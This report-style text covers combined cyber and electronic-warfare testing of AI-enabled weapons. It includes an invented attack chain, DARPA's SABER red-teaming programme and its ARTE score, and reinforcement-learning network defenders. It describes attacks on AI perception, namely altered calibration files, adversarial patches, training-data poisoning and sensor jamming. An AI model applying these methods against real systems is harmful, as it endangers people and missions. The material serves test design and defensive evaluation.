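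The choice of participants matters a great deal in a combined scenario. The 2026 manual requires cyber attackers, cyber defenders, operators and design engineers, but does not name electronic warfare specialists. A group without one could easily assume that jamming is outside its remit. The 2024 manual suggests a working group with experts in cyber effects, spectrum effects and AI-based threats. CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, outlined a guidebook with further advice on cyber tests, including appendices on threats, attack surfaces, risk assessments and test infrastructure.

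### How likely is the intrusion to succeed?

For the weakness in the ground network, Gutierrez del Arroyo calculated the bomber's susceptibility, which is the chance that the attack gets through. The calculation multiplies seven factors:

S = 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 ≈ 0.45.

The factor of 0.8 is the chance that the attacker gains access to the network. If engineers cut it to 0.2, for instance by isolating the network from others, and the other six factors stay the same, the susceptibility also falls to a quarter of its earlier value, about 0.11.

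Each factor is a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a condition holds if all the earlier ones do. In general,

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · … · P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of each step can give a badly wrong estimate of how often attackers complete them all. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half are beginners who succeed 10% of the time. Across all attackers, each step succeeds 50% of the time, which suggests a 25% chance of completing both. The true figure is 41%, because most attackers who complete the first step are skilled. Experts on the panel therefore need to estimate how likely an attacker who has completed the first step is to complete the second.

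The factors are also expert estimates, not measured frequencies. The susceptibility would be 0.27 if the four factors below 1.0 were each 0.1 too high, and 0.72 if they were each 0.1 too low. The figure of 0.45 is therefore much less precise than it looks. It is more useful for comparing repairs, because an error in a factor that the repair doesn't change affects the results before and after the repair equally.

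The repair lowers the risk only through the ground network, and an enemy blocked there can try another route. If, for illustration, ten of the other 35 vectors each had an independent 3% chance of success, the repair would cut the chance that at least one attack succeeds from about 60% to about 35%. That is a much smaller improvement than the drop from 0.45 to 0.11 for that network suggests.

In the final phase of the example, the team assumes that the intrusion succeeds. Susceptibility measures only how likely an attacker is to get in, so the team has to examine a system the attacker has already entered to learn what the attacker could do to the mission and whether the crew could recover. If testers attempted the intrusion before every flight, and the estimate of 0.45 were right, more than half of the flights would provide no evidence about the consequences of an intrusion. The assumption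 also guards against an estimate that is too low.

Test controllers can apply the assumption with a white card, an instruction to proceed as though an event had happened. They might use one to give the red team a login to the ground network. The Department of Defense requires testers to report every white card and how it affected the results, so that readers do not mistake an assumed step for one the red team achieved.

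### An illustrative chain that separate tests would miss

The following chain extends the bomber example. It is an invented illustration and not part of Gutierrez del Arroyo's work. Suppose that the munition estimates its position in two ways, by satellite navigation and with an AI model that compares the camera's view of the ground with stored images. Its software combines the two estimates:

x = w · x_sat + (1 − w) · x_cam.

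While satellite navigation works, the software trusts it more and sets w to 0.95. When the signal disappears, the software sets w to 0 and relies on the camera and the model alone. The attack has five steps:

1. An intruder enters the ground network through its weakness.
2. The intruder alters a calibration file, which the munition uses to correct the camera's pictures before they reach the model. As a result, the model's estimate of the position shifts by a further 60 metres.
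3. The ground crew load the file into the munition with the rest of the mission data.
4. After the bomber releases the munition, the enemy jams satellite navigation around the target.
5. The munition switches to the altered camera feed and steers by a false position.

Suppose also that the satellite position is exact, that the camera's estimate is normally 5 metres off in the same direction, and that the munition must land within 10 metres of its target. The table shows how far from the target it lands.

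| | Satellite navigation works | Satellite navigation jammed |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct calibration file** | 0.25 m | 5 m |
| **Altered calibration file** | 3.25 m | 65 m |

A cyber team that tests the altered file without jamming sees a miss of 3.25 metres. It may report the intrusion, but would probably rate it as minor because the munition still hits the target. An electronic warfare team that jams a munition with the correct file sees a miss of 5 metres and concludes that the backup works. Adding the two effects to the normal error gives a predicted miss of only 8 metres, but the munition misses by 65 metres when the attacks are combined.

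Under DARPA's definitions, this is an attack on AI even though nobody has altered the model and it works as trained. The intruder corrupts the sensor input, and the model's wrong output makes the mission fail. The attack also depends on the jamming, which removes the more reliable source.

The combined chain is less likely to succeed than the intrusion alone because it has an extra step. If the intrusion has a 45% chance of success and the enemy then jams the signal in 60% of those cases, the overall chance is 27%. Ranking attacks by likelihood alone would put the intrusion first, even though it does almost no harm to the mission by itself.

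The munition could defend itself by comparing its two estimates while both are available. They would differ by 65 metres, which is enough to raise an alarm. But if the jamming starts before the camera can see the ground, the software never has two estimates to compare. The script should therefore include both early and late starts to the jamming.

Neither manual guarantees that testers would find this fault. The Department of War requires cyber tests with interrupted and low-bandwidth communications, but a team could meet that requirement by cutting the data link and leaving satellite navigation alone. The manual also lists tests of a complete attack chain and tests of cyber attack through the spectrum, but as separate types of test. The 2024 manual comes closer because it requires planners to evaluate the effects of coordinated attacks. Yet it allows a separate plan for each category of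 threat in cooperative tests, in which testers and developers work together to find weaknesses.

### Choosing test points

A test point is one combination of conditions that the team will try. Each added variable multiplies the number of possible combinations, so 36 vectors, four levels of jamming, three types of terrain and two kinds of weather give 864. Flying each combination only once would not show how much results vary by chance.

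A designed experiment changes several factors at once in a planned pattern, so the team can calculate the effect of each factor and how those effects depend on one another. Many testers' first instinct is instead to start from normal conditions and change one factor at a time. With five factors, this takes only six flights, but none of them combines intrusion with jamming.

Suppose the five factors are intrusion, jamming, terrain, time of day and release height, each with two settings. Testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32 flights. The team can halve this by writing each setting as +1 or −1 and making each flight's release height the product of its other four settings. In the resulting 16 flights, each combination of intrusion and jamming settings occurs four times, spread evenly over the other conditions.

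The team can then calculate the interaction between intrusion and jamming, which is how much the effect of one depends on the other:

I = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀).

Here y is the average miss distance. The first subscript is 1 if the calibration file is altered, and the second is 1 if the signal is jammed. The figures from the illustration give I = (65 − 5) − (3.25 − 0.25) = 57 metres. If individual flights vary with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the standard error of I over 16 flights is also 10 metres, so an effect of 57 metres would be easy to detect.

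The 16-flight design can separate the effect of each pair of factors from the effects of single factors and other pairs, provided that combinations of three or more factors matter little. With only eight flights, the effect of combining intrusion with jamming could look exactly like the effect of terrain. A programme limited to eight flights would do better to drop a factor or two than to leave unclear the effect of the attack it most wants to understand.

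The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), recommends designed experiments in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as a way to get more information from scarce resources and to combine data from separate events. Testers also need to report each condition separately. The average miss across the four cells in the table above is about 18 metres, which is not representative of any cell and obscures the most important one.

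The team has to choose where to record data in each run. For the munition, this means recording at least the calibration file as loaded, the model's estimate, the weight w and the point of impact. If the munition hits its target despite the attack, the defence worked if the ground crew's software rejected the altered file, but the hit is no evidence about the defence if the jammer was aimed in the wrong direction.

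The Department of Defense also wants data on whether the spectrum helps or hinders the cyber attack. For example, intruders who need a radio link to activate hidden code may lose that link when their own side starts jamming. A red team that schedules both attacks for the same minute might therefore produce a weaker attack than either one alone.

### Rules and safety limits

Before a test, the system's owner and the test team agree on rules of engagement. Under the Department of War's manual, these include lists of targets that the team may and may not attack. The test plan also sets out how freely the team may move through the system once inside. The manual forbids leaving out a component on the grounds that the team already knows it will fail. This matters in a combined scenario because a known weakness that seems harmless by itself may make the other half of the attack possible.

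The team has to check beforehand that its tools will do no unintended damage. For destructive tests, the programme should supply equipment that it can restore or do without. As a matter of common sense, the munition should have further limits, such as an inert warhead. The safety officer also needs a way to stop the jammer and end the flight without relying on any link under attack.

Cyber and electromagnetic attacks spread in different ways, so they need different boundaries. In *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions*, an analysis for the US Army Cyber Institute, Olson, Catudal and colleagues (2024) contrast risks limited by geography with risks limited by logic. The safety officer can draw a jammer's boundary on a map using its power, direction and surroundings. The boundary for malicious code depends on which computers exchange data, so the code may be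 able to reach a computer on another continent but not the one next to it.

Geographical limits can still be very wide. At 100 kilometres, with nothing in the way, the signal from the one-watt jammer in the earlier calculation would be 80 times stronger than the satellite's, and an airliner at cruising height often has a clear view that far. Receivers can tolerate some interference, but a more powerful military jammer would be dangerous at greater distances. The Department of Defense also uses the example of airborne jamming that deprives nearby airliners of satellite navigation to explain why public safety constrains tests.

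When a complete run would be unsafe, the Department of War lets teams divide the attack chain into separate events and fill gaps with simulation. The combined data should then support the same evaluation as a single event would. This works only if each event starts in the state the previous one ended in. In the illustrative chain, the cyber team would have to give its altered calibration file to the team that flies the munition under jamming. If the second team used a clean file, the two events would repeat the separate tests that missed the fault.

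### Where to run the scenario

Choosing a venue means trading off realism, cost, control and freedom to jam. A simulation represents everything in software. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the munition's real computer receives artificial signals that imitate a flight. A cyber range is an isolated network on which teams can attack real software. On an open-air range, real vehicles and transmitters operate outdoors. The ratings in the table are general, and a particular facility may differ.

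| Venue | Realism | Cost per run | Repeatability | Limits on jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Depends on how well its models match reality | Low once built | Exact, if the team wants it | None |
| Hardware in the loop | Real electronics, artificial surroundings | Moderate | High | Few, if signals stay in cables or a shielded room |
| Cyber range | Real software and network traffic, often no radio environment | Moderate | High, because staff can reset the network | Few, because little or nothing is transmitted |
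| Open-air range | Real flight, weather and signals | High | Low | Strict |

Testing the whole bomber scenario takes more than one venue. A team could use simulation to search thousands of combinations for the worst ones, carry out the intrusion on a cyber range, and load the altered file into the munition's real computer in a hardware-in-the-loop laboratory. A few open-air flights would then show whether the predictions are accurate. If the laboratory tests predict a miss of 65 metres but the munition misses by 20 metres in flight, the team has to find out why before it trusts the laboratory results for conditions it has not tested in flight.

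The Department of War also exempts tests on closed cyber ranges from the usual security authorisations and from the requirement for a certified red team. On its operational networks, the department requires red teams to be certified by the National Security Agency. It tells teams to use closed ranges instead of live systems where an attack might endanger people or interrupt real operations.

DOT&E reported that all four kinds of venue had gaps in fiscal 2025. The most serious for a combined scenario may be in simulation. DOT&E wrote that developers still needed to build cyber and spectrum effects into the accredited simulations for long-range attack chains, and to improve simulations so that they allow attacks in sequence. The illustrative chain depends on sequence, because the intruder alters the file hours or days before the jamming makes it dangerous. A simulation that handles one attack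 at a time would miss how the two combine, as separate cyber and electromagnetic tests do.

Simulations also need good models of the enemy. DOT&E reported that operational tests of recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community. Rival powers were developing weapons faster than the department could build validated models of them. The Joint Simulation Environment, which the Navy and Air Force use for tests that are too complex or secret for open ranges, needed more transmitters and weapons as well as advanced cyber threats.

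For autonomous systems, the office recommended investing in a credible artificial range that can include real hardware and real software. Cyber ranges needed harmless background traffic as well as malicious traffic, so that operators would have to find an attack among ordinary activity. Without harmless traffic, a defence can look better than it is, as in the earlier example of model copying.

DOT&E also asked for networks that resemble an enemy's, for use in tests of US cyber weapons. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) replaced the rules for such tests in July 2026, but the new rules do not themselves provide those networks.

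The outdoor ranges' airspace had become too small for the weapons and threats. The ranges also needed more, and more varied, jammers and other transmitters to imitate the crowded spectrum of a war against a major power. Another request was for mobile instruments to record which signals were actually present during a test. Without that record, a team cannot tell whether the jammer or something else caused the munition to lose its satellite signal.

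In its report, DOT&E asked for enough movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with realistic surfaces, camouflage and decoys. These matter for testing AI that recognises targets, because a model that finds bare replicas on an uncluttered test range may do much worse against vehicles that a crew has tried to hide, even without a computed adversarial pattern.

There was also a shortage of staff. DOT&E called for more trained red teams and for expertise in AI-based attack and defence and in systems that exchange mission data by radio. A combined scenario needs all of these at once. The office also planned to study the effects of recent cuts to the testing workforce, which may have worsened the shortage since.

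Teams can still run combined tests despite these gaps, and DARPA's SABER programme plans to attack AI-enabled systems in field exercises. However, the gaps limit what a team can conclude. A scenario with one old jammer and a simulated intrusion can reveal a fault like the one in the calibration file, but passing it would be weak evidence that the munition could survive a modern enemy.

### British and NATO practice

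British doctrine has combined the two fields since at least 2018, under the name cyber and electromagnetic activities. In 2025 Britain announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command, which should make it easier to involve both kinds of specialist in one test. Britain publishes far less than the United States, however, about how it tests individual systems.

The best-known exercises in the NATO world mainly train people. In Locked Shields, organised by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, national teams defend simulated networks against a live red team. In NATO's own Cyber Coalition exercise, allies practise cooperating during cyber incidents. The workshop for Kunertova's study, on a mass drone attack in the Baltic region, resembled a tabletop analysis but was about NATO's choice of response. Such events can supply realistic missions and attack chains, but they do not show whether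 a particular munition works under combined attack. Detailed results from tests that do show this are usually classified in both America and Europe.

### Are test threats too strong?

Critics complain that test threats can be unrealistically strong. A red team may receive a login, design documents and a jammer in the ideal position, and then defeat a system that a real enemy might never reach. Engineers may then spend money defending against an improbable attack while the system remains exposed to more likely ones. The bomber example partly supports this complaint. If controllers grant the red team network access, they raise the factor for that step from 0.8 to 1.0 and the susceptibility from 0.45 to 0.57. If they grant every step, the susceptibility rises to 1.0. A report that the attack "succeeded" would then mislead anyone who did not know which steps the controllers had assumed.

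The test office, DOT&E, has long seen the opposite problem, with red teams weaker than the attackers a system may face. In its fiscal 2016 report, it noted that some programmes and networks had in recent years shown effective defences for the first time, but only against red teams that imitated attackers with limited abilities. Its *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019, which drew on nearly 40 assessments with commands and services and more than 60 operational test events, described a widening gap between the department's red teams and nation-state attackers. A system that survives its test may therefore still fail against a major power.

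Commanders have sometimes made tests easier. Federal News Network reported the test office's finding that many had actively resisted realistic cyber scenarios in their regular exercises. US Pacific Command instead had a red team act as a persistent opponent for a year at a time. According to the test office, this helped the command find and fix critical weaknesses that might otherwise have gone undetected. A white card cannot easily make up for a red team's lack of time. An enemy could place an altered calibration file months before a war, while a red team booked for two weeks has to rush, and defenders who know the dates will be unusually alert.

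The office's case has weaknesses. It is partly an argument for more resources for its own field, and the public reports do not quantify the gap because the details are classified. The evidence also concerns cyber attack rather than electronic warfare, where the shortage of modern jammers suggests that test threats are often too weak but does not show by how much.

Both sides can be right, because a red team with a free login has more access than most enemies but may have less skill, time and equipment than the best of them. Testers can reduce the dispute by running the same chain at several levels of threat, for instance with and without the free login, and with an older and a newer jammer. The Department of War requires cyber test reports to state the level of threat portrayed, the evidence of success and any use of white cards. A commander can then see that the munition withstood a moderately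 skilled intruder and an old jammer, but failed when the intruder was already inside.

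## DARPA's SABER programme and how it scores an attack

SABER is one attempt to fill the shortage of red teams with AI expertise. DARPA invited bids for the two-year programme in March 2025. Contractors develop ways to attack AI, and a red team led by government staff tries them in the field on a ground vehicle and a drone. DARPA also published the formula it will use to score the attacks.

### Why DARPA said operational red-teaming did not exist

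"Operational AI red-teaming does not exist," Bastian wrote on a slide for bidders, referring to AI in battlefield systems. Many companies red-team their own chatbots, and in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* he acknowledged that industry was moving forward with red-teaming generative AI. He complained that nobody was doing the same for the older kind of machine learning used in battlefield systems, and that testers had concentrated too much on the model. SABER's red team attacks the complete system and can go through any part of the pipeline that feeds the AI.

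Bastian's slides list four gaps. Red teams had no adequate tools for such attacks, no procedures for carrying out a whole attack chain against AI, and no test ground where they could combine cyber, physical and digital attacks. No organisation in the US Defense Department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

On its programme page, DARPA makes a milder version of the claim, that there is "limited ability" to assess deployed systems, which fits the public record better. RAND had already field-tested an attack on AI in its camera trial with a Jeep, though the trial involved neither intrusion nor jamming. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian described combined attacks as the part "we haven't fully explored", though secret tests may have gone further.

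### One red team with four sets of skills

DARPA's remedy is a single team that combines physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and EW methods (PACE). The physical methods mainly involve making things, such as printed patches. The solicitation for Bastian's programme gives examples of what each specialist might contribute. A printing expert could supply a glare-resistant material for patches, and an EW expert could subtly disturb several sensors with emissions in different parts of the spectrum. A cyber expert could break into a store of training data and poison it so that the model performs badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges.

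Several contractors develop these techniques, and another combines them into a toolkit. The blue teams are existing government research projects that lend their vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include national laboratories and military operators, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks.

Each method of delivery changes the attack, so building the toolkit takes more than collecting programs. In the decal experiments described earlier, for example, the printer dulled the colours that the optimisation had produced. The toolkit therefore has to compute a pattern for the particular printer, or a false signal for the particular transmitter, often with little knowledge of the target. In the long run, Bastian wants an AI agent that takes a description of a system's pipeline and recommends which attacks to try.

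The government team designs the exercises, delivers the attacks and measures the damage, so it is partly evaluating its own work. DARPA could reduce this problem by having people who take no part in the attacks measure the damage, but the solicitation does not require this.

### The ground vehicle and the drone

Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing techniques, to set a baseline. In the other three, it adds the contractors' new tools. The table shows the differences between the two systems that matter to an attacker.

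| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| **Red team's aim** | Lower the average speed on the way to a goal | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| **Likely sensors** | Camera, thermal imager, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Camera, perhaps a thermal imager |
| **Light** | Ambient light and the vehicle's own | Ambient light only |
| **Movement** | Constrained, in two dimensions | Free, in three dimensions |
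| **Opportunity to attack** | Predictable paths | The drone may approach from any direction |
| **Planned location** | West Coast | East Coast |

Seizing the controls is out of scope, so the red team has to slow the ground vehicle by attacking its perception. The AI estimates the vehicle's position, labels the terrain and builds a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. Planning software uses the map to work out which ground the vehicle can cross, and with what certainty, then chooses a route and a speed.

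A simple calculation shows how bad perception makes a vehicle slow down. A cautious planner drives no faster than the vehicle can stop within the distance d that it perceives clearly, so with braking deceleration a and no reaction time, the top speed is

v = √(2ad).

With a deceleration of 3 m/s² and a clear view of 30 metres, the limit is 13.4 m/s, or 48 km/h. If an attack shortens the clear view to 10 metres, the limit falls to 28 km/h. The limit varies with the square root of the clear view, so an attacker has to cut the view to a quarter to halve the speed. A phantom obstacle is more efficient if the planner treats it as real, because the vehicle then stops.

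One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving without a crew. DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this in its answer. RACER is a plausible source because it has produced working vehicles. DARPA has since completed the programme's eighth and final experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

In the drone exercise, the red team attacks the autonomy that the blue team is adding to protect the drone against jamming. Bastian chose two very different systems, hoping that attack methods that work on both would also work on others. Two systems are a small sample for this, especially since they differ in so many ways. If an attack works on the vehicle but fails on the drone, the exercises alone may not show whether the sensors, the light or the movement made the difference.

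### Access, several sensors and poisoned data

Under the solicitation, the red team will receive no passwords, no copy of the model's weights before an attack and no backdoors already planted in the sensors. Yet in its answers to bidders, DARPA said it would vary how much the red team knows, from hidden-box to white-box access, to see how much difference this makes. White-box access is hard to reconcile with withholding the weights, unless the red team steals them first or DARPA relaxes the rule for some runs. As with white cards, anyone publishing a score would need to state what the red team was given.

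DARPA also told bidders that the red team must consider several sensors together. The difficulty of the attack then depends on how the software combines their readings. Suppose a printed pattern hides a truck from the drone's camera on 50% of passes and a cold panel hides it from the thermal imager on 40%, independently of each other. The attack hides the truck on only 20% of passes if either sensor is enough to report it, but on 70% if the software requires both sensors to agree. A hidden-box attacker would not know which rule the drone follows.

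Poisoning an AI's training data takes longer than a week in the field. Each exercise therefore includes a working pipeline for retraining the AI, and the blue team could train on corrupted recordings in the two or three months between experiments. A bidder asked whether the blue team would definitely use those recordings. DARPA did not guarantee it, but said it would test poisoned data pipelines. The lack of a guarantee is realistic, since an enemy cannot be sure which recordings the other side will keep.

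To measure the harm from poisoned data, testers need to train a second model on the same data without the poison. For an adversarial patch, they can compare runs with and without it. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h, and retraining on clean data would raise this to 25 km/h, but retraining on poisoned data leaves it at 20. The poison has made the vehicle a fifth slower than it would have been, but testers would miss this if they compared the poisoned model only with the old one.

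The red team may watch the results of its attacks but will not exchange information with the blue team during the runs. DARPA plans to experiment with stealth, or how noticeable the attacks are. An attack's effect on a human supervisor's decisions also counts. An attack that slows the vehicle but makes its supervisor suspicious may be less useful than a milder one that the supervisor mistakes for mud on a lens.

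SABER excludes generative AI, so it will not test the prompt injection attacks described earlier. Bidders could assume that each vehicle or drone operates alone, though DARPA did not rule out an experiment with swarms. SABER also does not cover improving the blue team's defences. The red team will tell the blue team what it found, but the programme does not fund repairs or tests of them.

### The ARTE formula

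DARPA scores the red team with the AI Red Team Effectiveness Metric:

ARTE = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C).

P is performance under attack divided by normal performance. If the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the attack reduces this to 12 km/h, P is 0.6. T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, and C is the cost of doing so. DARPA will convert T and C to a scale from 0 to 1, and will decide how after each exercise's baseline experiment. The three θ values are weights that add up to one and can differ between exercises. Lower values of P, T and C all raise the score. The minimum score is 1, for an attack that takes the longest time, costs the most and does not reduce performance. There is no maximum score.

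Suppose the weights are equal and P = 0.6, T = 0.5 and C = 0.4. The weighted mean is 0.5, so the score is 2.0. DARPA wants the score to be 10% above the baseline by the second experiment, 20% above it by the third and 40% above it by the fourth. The table shows two ways to reach these targets, by increasing only the damage or by reducing only the time and cost.

| Experiment | Target score | Weighted mean | P, if T and C stay the same | T + C, if P stays the same |
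|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 2.0 (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Month 3 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Month 6 | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Month 9 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

To reach the final target by damage alone, the red team would have to slow the vehicle from 12 km/h to about 3.4 km/h, which is less than walking pace. It could also reach the target with an attack that still leaves the vehicle at 12 km/h if time and cost together fell by nearly half. Both are real improvements, but the difference between them would matter to a commander.

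Time and cost matter because an enemy has a limited budget and may have only hours before a drone arrives. Much academic research reports only the success rate, which RAND's work showed can mean little if the attack needs a patch the size of a football field. DARPA says the formula should identify a range of workable trade-offs instead of a single best attack.

The definition of P used here comes from the solicitation. Bastian's slides also define P in words as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, but their table for the drone lists the mission success rate as the normal measure and the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, the table would rank a useless attack above a strong one. Suppose the drone normally succeeds in 90% of missions, and T and C are as before. Under the solicitation's definition, an attack that cuts success to 30% has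 P = 0.33 and scores 2.4, while a useless attack has P = 1 and scores 1.6. If the failure rate is used for performance under attack, the strong attack has P = 0.78 and scores 1.8, and the useless one has P = 0.11 and scores 3.0. The table probably just lists what each side is trying to increase, and the solicitation's definition is the only one that makes sense.

The slides also call the inverse of the score a proxy for operational security risk. The inverse is the weighted mean, which gets smaller as attacks get better, so a low value would have to mean high risk. The proxy also leaves out how likely an enemy is to attempt the attack.

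### What the score hides

Because the formula adds damage, time and cost together, different attacks can have the same score. For example, cheap decoys that cut the vehicle's speed by a tenth (P = 0.9, T = 0.1, C = 0.2) score the same as an intrusion that cuts it by four fifths (P = 0.2, T = 0.5, C = 0.5). The last column of the table shows the score for doing nothing, assuming that zero time and cost count as 0 on DARPA's scale.

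| Weights for P, T and C | Decoys | Intrusion | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, the decoys and the intrusion get the same score. Doing nothing scores higher than either and passes the 2.8 target from the earlier example. No red team would submit a non-attack, but the same formula also favours attacks that take almost no time or money and do almost no damage. Doing nothing scores 1/θP, while an attack that stops the vehicle completely at the greatest time and cost scores 1/(1 − θP). The successful attack scores higher only if θP is more than one half. DARPA could avoid the problem by choosing such a weight, or by refusing to score any attack that does less than a set amount of damage, but the solicitation does neither.

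How DARPA converts time and cost matters as much as the weights. Suppose an attack takes 20 hours and costs $20,000, and DARPA divides these by 40 hours and $50,000. T is then 0.5 and C is 0.4, as in the first example, and with P = 0.6 the score is 2.0. If DARPA doubled both divisors, the same attack would score 2.9, a rise of 43%. Keeping the divisors fixed after the baseline experiment prevents such changes within an exercise, but it does not make the vehicle's scores comparable with the drone's or settle what happens if a later attack costs more than the chosen maximum.

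It is also unclear whose costs C should measure. DARPA told bidders that their research costs would shape the metric and that it would measure their use of computing power. If a team spends $1 million developing a patch that costs $1,000 to print, the first use costs $1,001,000, but over 100 uses the average is $11,000. An enemy planning a long war would use the lower figure. Its wages and prices would also differ, and it might already own the jammer. DARPA has little past experience to draw on. The notice of BAE Systems' award under Bastian's programme lists limited or no historical data on the effort required as one reason for paying costs as they arise instead of a fixed price.

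P has its own weakness in the ground exercise. An attacker who shifts the vehicle's estimated position could send it at full speed to the wrong place. Its average speed would be normal, so P would be 1 even though the mission had failed. Testers can correct for this by measuring how fast the vehicle approaches its goal, or by counting failed journeys separately.

A week allows only a limited number of missions, so chance also affects the score. Suppose the drone succeeds in 18 of 20 missions without an attack and 11 of 20 with one. P is then 0.61, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.93. With T and C as before, the score could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 could easily be due to chance.

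Even a large and certain rise in the score would not fully confirm Bastian's hypothesis that a red team with the latest methods in all four fields assesses AI-enabled systems better than a team without them. The exercises compare early experiments with later ones, and by month nine the red team has also had eight months to learn about its target. Other changes could lower the score, because the blue team may act on the red team's feedback and the ground vehicle faces increasingly difficult terrain. DARPA could separate these influences by repeating some of the baseline attacks in month nine. If the old techniques also do 40% better by then, the new tools account for little of the improvement.

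Reporting P, T and C separately for each attack would solve most of these problems. Readers could then discard any attack that another beats on all three measures and weigh the rest according to their own circumstances. The designed experiments that Bastian plans would also help show which conditions affect each figure.

### Contracts and progress in 2026

DARPA had planned to start SABER in early November 2025, but the first contracts took effect on 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4,699,075 and runs until 31 January 2028, according to *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in HigherGov's database of US government contracts. DARPA received 51 bids. HigherGov also lists a two-year contract with BAE Systems worth up to $3,888,370. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in March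 that more awards might follow.

Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. It leads work on physical attacks and will take part in the field tests. Its partner is Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems. The three awards total about $12.6 million. None of the announcements identifies the contractor that will build the toolkit.

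If DARPA has kept to the solicitation's timetable, counted from February, the ground exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, with its first three experiments in June, August and November 2026. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. These dates are inferred from the contracts.

No results from SABER, not even a baseline score, were public by December 2026. Their absence is little indication of how the experiments have gone, because everyone who attends needs a secret-level clearance or higher and contractors must get DARPA's approval before they publish anything. DARPA expects organisations including the Pentagon's test office, US Cyber Command and the Army office that supplies training and test equipment to take over the methods, so they may see the findings long before outsiders do.

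## Validating software that defends networks on its own

Armed forces are developing AI that defends computer networks, and they want some of it to act before anyone has read the alert. Rice, Park and Kwasinski note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that an intruder can move between machines within minutes, while the alerts analysts receive are mostly noise. Many organisations already use playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known pattern appears. A newer approach uses reinforcement learning to work out when to act. Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained this way in production use, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks.

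### Observation, action and cost

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested defending agents on a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The agents worked in a loop that repeated every 30 seconds:

1. Software collected new alerts from the monitoring programs on the machines.
2. It translated each alert into a possible attack step, such as an attempt to guess a password, and added it to a database of machines, users and connections.
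3. The agent took the database as input and chose one action: wait, power off a machine, or block traffic between a machine and other parts of the network.
4. The monitoring system sent the command to the machine or the firewall.
5. The scoring added the harm done by the attacker to the disruption caused by the agent.

Other simulators offer more actions. An agent may be able to stop a malicious process, restore a machine from a clean copy, or set up a decoy (a fake service that wastes an intruder's time).

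The agent has only partial information, because some intrusions cause no alert and many alerts come from ordinary work. Researchers call this kind of task a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t, the network is in a hidden state sₜ, the agent receives an observation oₜ, and its policy π picks an action, which affects the next state. Training searches for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. In the Swedish test, the cost of one step was

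r(t) = Σ [C(x) + I(x)] + Σ A(y),

where x runs over the machines under the attacker's control and y over those the agent has switched off. C, I and A are ratings from 1 to 5 for how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each machine matter. Blocking a machine's traffic costs half as much as switching it off. If an attacker is about to take over a machine with ratings of 3, 4 and 5, switching it off first costs 5 points a step instead of 7. Switching off the same machine when nobody is attacking it costs 5 points a step and gains nothing.

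Nyberg and colleagues trained the agents in a simulator because two million training steps, at 30 seconds each, would have taken almost two years on the range. The attacker in a simulator can be a script with fixed rules or probabilities, or a second learning program that earns points whenever the defender loses them. Farmer and Foster (2025) report that British defence research developed advanced adversaries to make defenders more robust. But two programs that practise only against each other may not learn to handle other opponents, so a validator still needs attackers that the defender has not trained against.

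### The CAGE challenges

The best-known contests for such agents are the CAGE challenges, which use a simulator called CybORG. A defence research partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand supports them. The first two challenges involved a small office network and the third a network of drones that relay each other's messages, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). *Canaries and Whistles* (2023) looked at ways to protect such drone networks with or without reinforcement learning.

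*Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) reports that Team Mindrake won the first challenge and a Cardiff University team won the second with a similar design. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), Mindrake trained one policy against "B-line", an attacker that heads straight for its target, and another against "Meander", which wanders through the network. A third policy chose which of the two to use. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a winning entry's average scores over 1,000 games of each kind, where zero is a perfect score.

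| Attacker | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −2.83 | −3.56 | −8.09 |
| Meander | −2.66 | −3.22 | −4.58 |
| An attacker that does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

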